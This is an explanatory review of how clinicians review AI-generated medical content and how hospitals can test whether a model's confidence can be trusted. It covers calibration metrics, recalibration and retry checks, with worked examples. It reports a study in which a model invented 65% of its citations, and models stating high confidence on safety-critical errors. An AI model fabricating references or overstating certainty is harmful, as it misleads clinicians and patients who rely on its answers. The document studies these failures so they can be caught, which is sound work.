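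Ben Shitrit and colleagues studied physicians' satisfaction with answers to clinical questions. They recruited five mid-level hospital physicians, each from a different field and none with formal training in language models. In the first stage, each physician put five real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a product built for medical use, and rated the answers. In the second, each submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each without knowing the source, three from the models and one from a human researcher who had searched the literature by hand. The research team gave all four answers the same layout, length and style.

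Median satisfaction with the models' answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages. The researchers then checked the references and reported that 65% of o1's citations did not exist, while OpenEvidence had invented none. Physicians were still no more satisfied with OpenEvidence. Across all three models, satisfaction correlated weakly and inconsistently with citation quality.

The researchers did not measure clinical accuracy, so the study doesn't show that satisfaction is unrelated to accuracy, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. An answer with invented references can still recommend the right treatment. The physicians also weren't checking the references, and the ethics board did not allow them to use the answers to direct care, so they had less reason to look anything up. They did show some sensitivity to quality, rating the human answers, whose sources all existed, significantly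 higher for reliability and clarity, although the difference in overall scores was too small to rule out chance.

The study does give hospitals reason to be wary of using satisfaction surveys as a safety check. *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a trial of software that drafts reports on nerve and muscle tests, similarly found that physicians' satisfaction was unrelated to how much they had to revise the drafts.

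Clinicians can ask a model to explain its answer, but this produces more fluent prose and may not reveal an error. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. If a model gives the wrong dose with an explanation of how the kidneys clear the drug, the explanation may be correct, and a doctor who checks it could become more confident in the dose.

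### Anchoring on the first diagnosis

Anchoring is the tendency for an early answer to influence later judgement. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a swollen calf, and the first thing the doctor reads is "pneumonia", the fever and cough then seem to confirm it. The swollen calf seems like a separate problem, though it might point to a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. A referral letter from a colleague could have the same effect, so anchoring doesn't depend on special trust in machines.

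Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Explanations from a language model produced particularly strong deference when they came first. To reduce this effect, a hospital could have doctors record a diagnosis before the software shows its own. That takes time on every case, including the large majority in which the model is right, and it isn't possible when the model writes the first draft.

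In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians chose whether to consult the recommendation. The gap between the groups may therefore reflect both anchoring and automation bias, and the scores can't separate the two.

### Time pressure and rare errors

Doctors answer large numbers of patients' messages, often outside working hours, so the task is a good test of review under a heavy workload. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a misspelt drug name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis,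 a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician caught and corrected them all. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Of the 20 physicians, seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, and at least 13 missed each error. So for every error, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. A hospital that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have judged these physicians careful.

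The researchers suggest that the physicians' attention may have dropped because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. Psychologists call this vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during a long watch for something rare. Errors would probably be even rarer outside a simulation. If one draft in 100 contained a serious error and each draft took two minutes to read, a doctor would read for more than three hours, on average, to reach each error. A more accurate model would lengthen that time, which could make its reviewers less attentive.

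This explanation is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it because every physician saw the same proportion of errors. Rarity also can't fully explain why clinicians miss errors. In the Qazi trial, half the recommendations in the flawed group contained errors, and trained physicians still followed them, perhaps because nobody told them when they had been wrong.

There is even less direct evidence about time pressure, because none of these experiments gave some clinicians more time than others. The Qazi trial allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per vignette, so physicians can miss errors without extreme time pressure, though pressure presumably makes review worse. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients would spend an hour and a half editing, which would use up much of the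 time the software was supposed to save.

Doctors who use such tools at work are choosier than the simulation suggests. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In three studies of live use, clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, although the share in one of them later rose to 36%. Clinicians in that study sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another study, physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying.

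However, clinicians may reject a draft without having caught an error in it. In one of the studies, they complained about tone and relevance as well as accuracy, and a draft can be irrelevant or too effusive without being dangerous. A reply that calmly describes a stomach bug is neither irrelevant nor effusive, so a doctor who discards most drafts might well keep it. The usage rates also don't show how many of the replies that clinicians sent still contained an error.

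### Errors of omission

A wrong dose appears in the note, so a suspicious reader can look it up. But to notice a missing allergy, the reader has to remember the allergy or expect to see one, and the rest of the note may read well without it. Omissions may be especially hard to find for this reason, according to *For the record*, which also reports that clinically important errors persist even in controlled simulations.

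Omissions are also common. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues in which 25 of 100 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro had omissions and two had hallucinations. Omissions tend to be less serious than hallucinations. In Asgari and colleagues' evaluation of AI-written notes, 16.7% of omissions could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them, compared with 44% of hallucinated sentences. But there were more than twice as many omissions as hallucinations per 100 sentences, so the two kinds of error may do similar damage.

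Physicians do notice some of these errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than hallucinations, and the comments include only the omissions they noticed. One hallucination changed a single word, describing the narrowing of a heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", which could lead to a different treatment.

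Reviewers might catch more errors if they knew where to look. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that scribes most often left out social and psychological context, normal findings and symptoms that the patient had reported. It suggests that clinicians concentrate on these areas when they can't check everything. Looking for specific omissions is easier than judging whether a fluent note is complete. But this won't help with unusual omissions, and a doctor who concentrates on these areas may read the rest of the note less closely.

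### When review works

The best evidence for human review comes from dictated notes. *For the record* states that review reduced the proportion of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which examined 217 notes that 144 physicians dictated at two American health systems in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own careful transcript of every recording and compared it with the note at each stage.

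| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Most of the improvement happened before the physician saw the note. The number of clinically significant errors fell by 427 after the transcriptionist's work and by another 20 after the physician's. Halving the remaining errors is still useful, and those errors were probably harder to spot, since the transcriptionist had already missed them. But the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% mainly reflects the work of a specialist who had the original recording and no other task.

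Some physicians seem to have barely read their notes. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous mark for the physician to replace. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The share of errors that were deleted words rose from 35% in the software's transcript to 41% in the signed notes. One physician dictated an order for oxycodone, a strong painkiller, to be taken only as needed. The software dropped that condition, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it.

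Several differences could explain why review worked better here than in the experiments with planted errors. The transcriptionist could compare the text with a recording, and the physician had seen the patient and dictated the note. The software also made more than seven errors per 100 words, so reviewers would have expected to find some. Many of the errors were absurd, such as "cereal" for "serial" and a patient "driving an Academy" where the physician had said "a Camry". A language model's errors usually make sense, so they are harder to notice.

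Of these differences, having a source for comparison probably matters most, but the study can't isolate its effect. Memory of the encounter doesn't seem to be enough. Physicians removed 59% of the remaining errors from notes of office visits but only 19% from notes of operations, although they had just taken part in the events in both cases. They removed 16% from discharge summaries, which can cover many days of care by many people. They removed about half of the clinically significant errors from each type of note, though the numbers were small.

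AI scribes fall between dictation and the experiments. The clinician was in the room and may remember what the patient said, but didn't choose the words of the note, and no transcriptionist has checked it. *For the record* says that some products keep the recording while others don't, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but the reviewer then has only memory to check the note against.

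A doctor who asks a model for a diagnosis or a dose has no right answer at hand to compare with the model's. The doctor can check the chart and reference works, but has little reason to when the model sounds confident.

### Whether an assured tone makes errors harder to catch

The experiments with planted errors show that clinicians miss many wrong statements in AI output, but not that they miss high-confidence errors more often than low-confidence ones. Researchers wrote the planted errors themselves, so the errors have no token probability or sampling agreement from the model. They resemble high-confidence errors only in tone. The Qazi trial also didn't include a hesitant version of the same wrong diagnosis for comparison.

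*Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but describes the idea as "not tested directly in the studies identified". A direct test would have to keep the wrong answer the same and change only how certain it sounds. Some clinicians would read "this is pneumonia" and others "this may be pneumonia, but I am not sure", and the researchers would compare how often each group caught the mistake. They would need to do the same with right answers, because hedging might make clinicians reject all answers more often.

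Hedging could plausibly help clinicians catch errors, because a phrase such as "check this against the patient's kidney function" gives the reader a next step that an assured answer doesn't. But hedging could become less effective if every answer contained it. Claude hedged every answer in the antibiotic study by Hambrick and colleagues, so the caveats could not have helped a doctor decide which answers to check. A hedged diagnosis may also anchor a reader almost as firmly as an assured one, since the reader still sees it first.

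High-confidence errors would be hard for reviewers to catch even if tone had no effect, because they are rare. Only about one in 50 of the GPT-4o exam answers that passed the token-probability cut-off was wrong, so a clinician reading them would seldom see an error. If clinicians missed those errors at the rate seen in the patient-message simulation, at least 65% would affect a patient's care. The true rate could be higher, because the cut-off would have removed the doubtful answers that might have kept the reviewer alert.

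## Checking whether a model's confidence can be trusted

Because reviewers miss so many errors, a hospital might want software that uses the model's confidence to pick out doubtful answers for them. This only works if the confidence indicates how likely an answer is to be right. To check this, the hospital can run the model on cases with known answers and see whether the answers it gave at 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. Researchers call this match between confidence and accuracy calibration. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration, so a hospital will often have to run the check itself.

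### Running the check

The cases should come from the hospital's own records and resemble the intended use. A model that will answer dosing questions should be tested on past dosing questions, in roughly the natural mix of easy and hard ones. A set of unusually hard cases would make the model look more overconfident than it is in practice. Each case also needs an answer that doesn't come from the model, such as a dose that a pharmacist verified or a diagnosis that later tests confirmed. If the model answers in free text, a clinician has to decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes a case, grading 1,000 answers takes about 83 hours, which is likely to be most of the work.

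The hospital then runs every case through the system and records the confidence along with the answer. It has to use the same prompt, model version and measure of confidence that it will use in practice. It also has to check the software that extracts the answers. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, had models label microscope images of bowel tissue. An early version of their software searched the whole response for a tissue name, so it recorded "debris" when a model had labelled an image as background and explained that it contained no debris. For one model, a later version recorded a different label in 193 of 10,004 cases. That is only about 2%, but the high-confidence errors a hospital is looking for may be just as rare.

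Next, an analyst sorts the answers into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The analyst repeats this for each specialty and patient group, because a model's confidence can match its accuracy overall but not within a particular group. This takes many cases. Dividing 1,000 cases among 20 specialties leaves 50 in each, and if the model is right 90% of the time, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about eight points in either direction. Detecting rare errors takes even more cases. If a hospital checks 150 high-confidence answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 2%.

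### Three scores and a worked example

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

N is the total number of answers. For each group b, n_b is the number of answers, acc(b) is the share that were right and conf(b) is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

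The Brier score needs no groups, because it compares the confidence in each answer with the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, written as a fraction, and y_i is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 60% adds 0.36.

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It considers every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer:

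AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 past cases through a model that only ever states a confidence of 95% or 60%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 720 | 80 | 90% |
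| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |

The first group's confidence is five percentage points too high and the second group's is exactly right, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.04. The Brier score is (720 × 0.05² + 80 × 0.95² + 120 × 0.40² + 80 × 0.60²) / 1,000 = 0.122. There are 840 × 160 = 134,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 57,600 of these pairs, and 67,200 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.68.

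An ECE of 0.04 is low, but 80 of the model's 160 errors were at 95% confidence. Perfect calibration wouldn't remove them all. If the model were right on exactly 95% of the 800 answers it gave at that confidence, 40 would still be wrong. The hospital would know to expect 40 errors, but it couldn't use the confidence rating to find them because the 760 right answers would have the same rating.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If this model had stated 84% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, because 84% of its answers were right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and its Brier score would be 0.134, only a little worse than its actual 0.122. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) points out that AUROC stays the same when all the confidence values are rescaled without changing their order, so a good AUROC doesn't show that a model is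 well calibrated. A hospital needs AUROC to judge whether confidence can be used to pick out errors, and calibration to know how many errors to expect at each confidence level.

### Stated confidence

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions, made up of 655 from licensing exams in five specialties and two GPT-4 rewordings of each. The models had to divide 100% confidence among the four options. On average, they gave 76.1% to their chosen answer when it was right and 74.4% when it was wrong.

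The paper reports that individual models' average confidence differed by 0.6 to 5.4 points between right and wrong answers, with the largest gap for GPT-4o, but the paper's table lists a gap of 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B. Four of the 12 models were slightly more confident when they were wrong, but the difference was statistically significant only for Qwen2-7B. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 64.4% when it was right and 59.0% when it was wrong. Its ratings had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If the ratings followed bell curves, the AUROC would be about 0.60.

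Newer models are more accurate, and some have fairly good calibration on exam questions. Boie and colleagues gave six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties and asked for a rating in a separate prompt after each answer. These are the averages across specialties:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
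| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. GPT-5's smaller versions were less well calibrated than the full model, which matters to a hospital considering one to save money. But neither accuracy nor ECE measures whether a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, so these results don't show that stated confidence has become a better way to pick out errors.

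ECE doesn't measure how often a model is confidently wrong, since it includes gaps between confidence and accuracy in both directions and at every level of confidence. Boie and colleagues also suggest that an ECE of 0.10 implies a confidently wrong recommendation in at least one of every ten decisions, but that doesn't follow. A model that rates every answer at 50% and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 and no high-confidence errors. The model in the worked example has an ECE of only 0.04, but 8% of all its answers are high-confidence errors.

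High confidence ratings on dangerous errors are similarly hard to interpret. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, with and without details such as the patient's age and insurance, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Of the safety-critical errors, 88.4% had a rating of 8 or more: all 7 by Grok, 106 of 113 by GPT-4o mini and 16 of 26 by Claude.

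However, almost all the answers had high ratings, whether right or wrong. The paper's other rates imply that GPT-4o mini rated about 99% of its answers 8 or higher, and Claude about 97%. GPT-4o mini's serious errors therefore had high ratings nearly as often as its other answers did. Only 62% of Claude's serious errors had high ratings, so its rare low ratings may have been a somewhat useful warning. Sending every Claude answer rated 7 or below to a clinician would have caught 10 of its 26 serious errors while flagging only about 3% of its answers.

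These counts are approximate. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the answers and agreed with specialists on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200. The paper also reports a total of 131 safety-critical errors in one place, but its counts for the three models add up to 146.

### Token probability

For multiple-choice questions, token probability separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. Bentegeac and colleagues found this in all nine models they tested. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.70 for GPT-4o (the abstract gives 0.52 and 0.68). The AUROC of the answer letter's token probability was 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.87 for GPT-4o.

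GPT-4o's Brier scores hardly reflected this advantage, at 0.09 for token probability and 0.10 for stated confidence. Because GPT-4o's accuracy was 89%, assigning 89% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.098, about the same as its stated confidence. When a model is usually right, its Brier score can look good even if its confidence contains little information.

The advantage of token probability also depended on the language and on which tokens the researchers counted. On an exam from mainland China, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b. For Llama 3.1-70b on the American questions, scoring every token in the response gave an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for scoring the answer letter alone.

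Doctors rarely ask multiple-choice questions, and the results for open-ended diagnosis are less favourable. Ren and colleagues took American exam questions, removed the options and asked Llama-3.1 for a diagnosis. They also asked it for diagnoses based on two sets of conversations between doctors and patients. On the exam cases, the best token-based measure had an AUROC of 0.766, compared with 0.641 for the best form of stated confidence. On the conversations, stated confidence did better, with AUROCs of 0.670 versus 0.593 on one set and 0.636 versus 0.560 on the other.

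Each set had only 171 to 231 cases, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The scores are also for the best of ten token-based measures on each set, so a hospital that had to choose one measure in advance would probably do worse. Entropy, for example, had an AUROC of 0.766 on the exam cases but 0.501 on one set of conversations.

As with the 1,000 mg dose, an average over tokens can hide uncertainty about the token that matters. When Llama-3.1 incorrectly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", it was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant", but the other four were easy to predict, so the average probability was 0.754. Long medical terms are especially prone to this because most of their tokens only complete a word that the model has already started.

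A model's average confidence can closely track its accuracy even when its confidence in a single diagnosis is a poor guide to whether that diagnosis is correct. Ren and colleagues gave models increasing amounts of information about each case. On one set of conversations, GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose almost exactly in step with its accuracy (correlation 0.989), but its confidence in individual diagnoses separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.682. GPT-4.1 tended to be more confident when it had more information, as it should, but its wrong diagnoses often had confidence ratings as high as its right ones.

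The choice of confidence measure can affect a whole consultation. Researchers built a system that questioned a simulated patient until its confidence passed a threshold, then gave a diagnosis. When they measured confidence by average token probability, the system stopped after about five utterances and was right in 24% of cases. When they used the model's stated confidence instead, it continued for about 25 utterances and was right in 36%.

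### How the prompt changes confidence

GPT-4o's measured calibration varies between studies. In Omar's study it was underconfident, with an average confidence of 63% and an accuracy of 74%. Boie and colleagues found it the worst calibrated of the six models they tested, while Bentegeac and colleagues judged its calibration satisfactory. The researchers used different questions and asked for confidence in different ways, so a published result can't replace testing the model with a hospital's own prompt.

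Changing a prompt can also make a model more confident, which is easy to mistake for an improvement. Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, gave eight models 1,269 descriptions of epileptic seizures and had them estimate how likely each seizure was to have started in each of seven brain regions. The researchers calculated confidence from how concentrated those estimates were, ranging from 0 if a model spread the likelihood evenly to 1 if it put all of it on one region.

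Adding five examples to the prompt raised average confidence by 13.75%. Examples that included a specialist's reasoning raised it by 21%, and running the prompt five times and keeping the most typical response raised it by 35.25%. Accuracy and Brier scores improved too, so some of the extra confidence was justified. But the median gain in accuracy was about the same for running the prompt five times (10.02%) as for the specialist's examples (9.49%), even though confidence rose much more. The confidence formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right, so a rise in confidence alone is no reason to prefer a prompt.

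Choosing a prompt for accuracy alone can make a model's confidence ratings uninformative, as Sinhal and colleagues found with MedGemma, a medical model that reads images and text. They tested several prompts and looked at the model's confidence only after picking the most accurate one. With that prompt, MedGemma gave 96% of the images the same rating, and its ratings did not help to separate right labels from wrong ones (AUROC 0.499). The ratings did help with a prompt that used step-by-step rules, which had been almost as accurate in the pilot test (0.294 against 0.301). Neither prompt made the model accurate enough for clinical use, but checking AUROC along with accuracy would have revealed the difference before the main test.

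Choosing a medical model doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gemma-3, the general model MedGemma was developed from, had an AUROC of 0.70 with the prompt that made MedGemma's ratings useless. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical adaptation of Llama-3.1, was less accurate and more overconfident than the original. These are only a few comparisons, and Sinhal and colleagues caution that the two models they tested may have differed in more than medical training.

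### Specialties and patient groups

Average calibration can hide large differences between specialties. Across the six models in Boie's study, ECE averaged 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that rated every answer at 90% would still have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance, so small differences between specialties may be noise. A gap of 0.10 is harder to attribute to chance, though the researchers didn't control for question difficulty.

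A model can also be overconfident on one kind of case without being overconfident overall. The model tested in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was slightly underconfident overall. The exception was cases with moderate Alzheimer-type symptoms and conflicting signs of depression, where it was right 44.4% of the time at an average confidence of 72.8%. These figures are rough because they come from only nine trials. Still, a hospital testing a model could deliberately include cases that fall between two common diagnoses, since a random sample may contain very few of them.

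Details about the patient that are irrelevant to the answer can change both a model's accuracy and its confidence. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both to 2,364 exam questions. They tested nine models and measured confidence by how much a model's ten answers to each question agreed. When the sentence stated that the patient identified as homosexual, OpenBioLLM-70B's accuracy fell by 7.2 points and its Brier score rose by 32%. GPT-5.1 changed less, with its accuracy falling by 1.35 points from 89.2% and its Brier score rising by 6%. Stating that the patient was heterosexual had a smaller effect on both models.

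Part of each rise in the Brier score reflects the additional wrong answers, so the percentages overstate how much calibration worsened. The GPT-4.1-mini results are clearer evidence of a problem with confidence, because the model's accuracy fell by about three points while its confidence fell by only 0.13 points. A check for low confidence would have missed most of the change. In an open-ended version of one case, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. After the researchers added the sentence about sexual orientation, it attributed the kidney failure to HIV with high confidence, although nothing in the case supported that.

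A hospital can copy this method with little extra work by reusing cases it has already graded. It changes one detail that doesn't affect the right answer and runs the cases through the model again. The known answers still apply, so nobody has to collect separate cases for each patient group. This won't work for details such as age or pregnancy, which often change the right answer. For those, the hospital needs enough real cases from each group.

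### Recalibration

If a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low, software can correct the numbers without changing the model. The usual method is temperature scaling. This temperature is separate from the sampling temperature, because it adjusts the confidence after the model has answered. For stated confidence, *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

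new confidence = σ(logit(c) / T)

Here c is the original confidence as a fraction, logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ is the inverse of logit, which turns the result back into a fraction. A temperature T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it towards 0% or 100%. An analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest calibration error on one set of graded cases, then tests it on others, because testing it on the same cases would make the correction look better than it is.

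In the worked example, the best value of T is about 1.34. It turns 95% into 90%, which matches that group's accuracy, and 60% into 57.5%, which is slightly too low. The ECE falls from 0.04 to 0.005. A related method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logit by one number and adds another, so it could match both groups exactly. Neither method can correct a confidence of exactly 100%, because its logit is infinite. Software has to replace it with a slightly lower number first, which matters for models that often report 100% confidence.

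All 80 high-confidence errors keep their rank after the correction, because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order. The AUROC stays at 0.68, and the Brier score barely changes, from 0.122 to 0.120. The hospital now knows that about one in ten answers in the top group will be wrong, but it is no better at identifying which ones.

Correcting each specialty separately can change how answers rank by confidence. Suppose a rating of 95% is corrected to 94% for skin conditions and 80% for preventive medicine. The preventive medicine answers then rank lower, which improves the AUROC if they do contain more errors. This method requires enough graded cases in each specialty to set a separate temperature.

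Other ways of improving calibration can also change the ranking, but may change it only slightly. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested one on a small medical model that answers questions about images. The model's average ECE fell from 0.443 to 0.262, but its AUROC rose only from 0.495 to 0.551. The ratings became more realistic but were still little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

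### When the patients or the model change

*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) concludes that recalibrated confidence should stay reliable on new data of the same kind, but new patients may differ from those in the data used for recalibration. If a clinic starts treating people with more complicated illnesses, the answers in the highest-confidence group might be right 80% of the time instead of 90%. The software would still report 90%, because its only input is the model's confidence ratings.

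The best test of this used image classifiers instead of language models. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) set temperatures using one collection of chest X-rays and applied them to another. ECE didn't consistently improve, and the classifiers became more confident in their wrong answers in all four settings. The temperatures were below 1, which pushed confidence towards the extremes. That would help a model that is usually right but too cautious, but it also makes its errors look more certain.

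Language models may give no warning when a patient is unlike those they were validated on. Maximin Lange, a researcher quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), tested models on such patients and found that the models gave recommendations with the same numerical confidence as for textbook cases.

A new model version can also make an old correction wrong. Suppose the next version of the model in the worked example writes 99% where the old one wrote 95%, but is still right 90% of the time. The old temperature turns 99% into 97%, so the corrected confidence is seven percentage points too high.

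Two versions of a model can be about equally accurate but differ in calibration. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on questions about patient records. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.123, while Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.039. Since only 4.3% of the older model's answers were wrong, overconfidence can account for at most 0.043 of its ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, so the miscalibration would mainly have caused needless checks. A temperature that corrected this underconfidence would probably make the newer model overconfident, although the researchers didn't test that. Anyone who updates the model therefore has to repeat the calibration check, even if the accuracy stays the same.

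### When the vendor hides token probabilities

A hospital without access to token probabilities can still test the model's stated confidence, or run each case several times and measure how often the answers agree. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods and tested the 11 that need only the model's text on GPT-4.1. Depending on the set of cases, the AUROC was 0.628 to 0.682 for the best form of stated confidence and 0.593 to 0.667 for the best measure of agreement. Given pairs of one right and one wrong diagnosis, either method would rank the wrong one higher in roughly a third or more of them.

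The researchers also developed their own method, MedConf. The model first makes a diagnosis, and the software looks up that disease in medical references. The model then lists the symptoms the disease should cause, marks each one as present, missing or contradicted by what the patient reported, and gives a confidence score based on that list. The appendicitis diagnosis from the paper's made-up consultation scored only 30 out of 100 because several important symptoms were missing.

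With GPT-4.1, MedConf had an AUROC of 0.672 to 0.795, better than the other methods on all three sets of cases. It needs several steps for each diagnosis, so it is slower and costs more to run. Nobody has tested it on real patients, and it only works for diagnosis.

Partial access to token probabilities can be misleading. The service that Sinhal and colleagues used returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which for some images didn't include all nine tissue labels. Token probability seemed to do better than stated confidence on the first set of images, but stated confidence did better when the researchers looked only at images where all nine labels were available.

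A hospital can also measure accuracy by type of case, without using the model's confidence. If the model was right on 97% of past questions about common antibiotics and 80% of those about rare drug interactions, the hospital can use those rates as rough confidence scores for new questions of each type. This method gives all questions of the same type the same score, but it requires only graded cases and no help from the vendor. The hospital can also send its cases to the vendor and ask for the token probabilities of those answers alone. If the vendor won't release them, the hospital can ask for the AUROC and calibration results instead.

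## Asking the same model again

A hospital can use retries even without access to token probabilities. Software sends the same input to the same model several times and compares the answers before a clinician sees any of them. Retries catch many errors that come from guessing but miss self-consistent errors, where every run gives the same wrong answer.

### Running a retry check

The hospital first has to choose how many times to ask each question and at what temperature. In *Large Language Model Uncertainty Measurement and Calibration for Medical Diagnosis and Treatment*, Savage, Wang and colleagues ran each question 15 times on GPT-4 and three other models in 2024, because earlier research had found little benefit from more runs. They used temperatures of 0.5 and 1, because 0 gave too little variation to compare and settings above 1 produced disorganised answers. Each run has to start fresh,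 since a model that can see its previous answer may repeat it.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the temperature is lower. The model in the earlier example puts half its probability on a wrong dose of 1,000 mg at temperature 1, so five runs will all give that dose about 3% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the probability of that dose rises to 0.66, and five runs will all give it about 12% of the time. The wrong answer would therefore pass the check four times as often.

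Next, software groups the answers by meaning. If the answers are doses, it can convert the units and compare the numbers. Free text is harder to group. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to check whether two answers implied each other, and grouped them only if they did. "Give 1 g once a day" and "1,000 mg daily" imply each other. "Start amoxicillin" implies "start an antibiotic", but not the reverse, so those answers go into separate groups.

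This rule can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a broadcaster launched its digital service. One run answered 1998 and two answered 1 October 1998, and the software counted these compatible answers as disagreement. A looser rule might treat "moderate" and "severe" narrowing of a heart valve as the same finding. Savage and colleagues also tried converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists were. The similarity scores ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but nearly all the scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so a hospital couldn't read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

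After grouping the answers, the software can either return the most common one or flag the case for a person whenever there is more than one group. AI researchers call the first option "self-consistency", a term that is easy to confuse with "self-consistent error".

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make an error more likely, while flagging disagreement between the same runs can catch it. Suppose a model gives the same wrong dose in 60% of its runs and the right dose in the other 40%. A majority vote is wrong 68% of the time over five runs and 79% over 15, because more runs make the most frequent answer more likely to win. A rule that flags any disagreement among five runs would send the case to a person 91% of the time.

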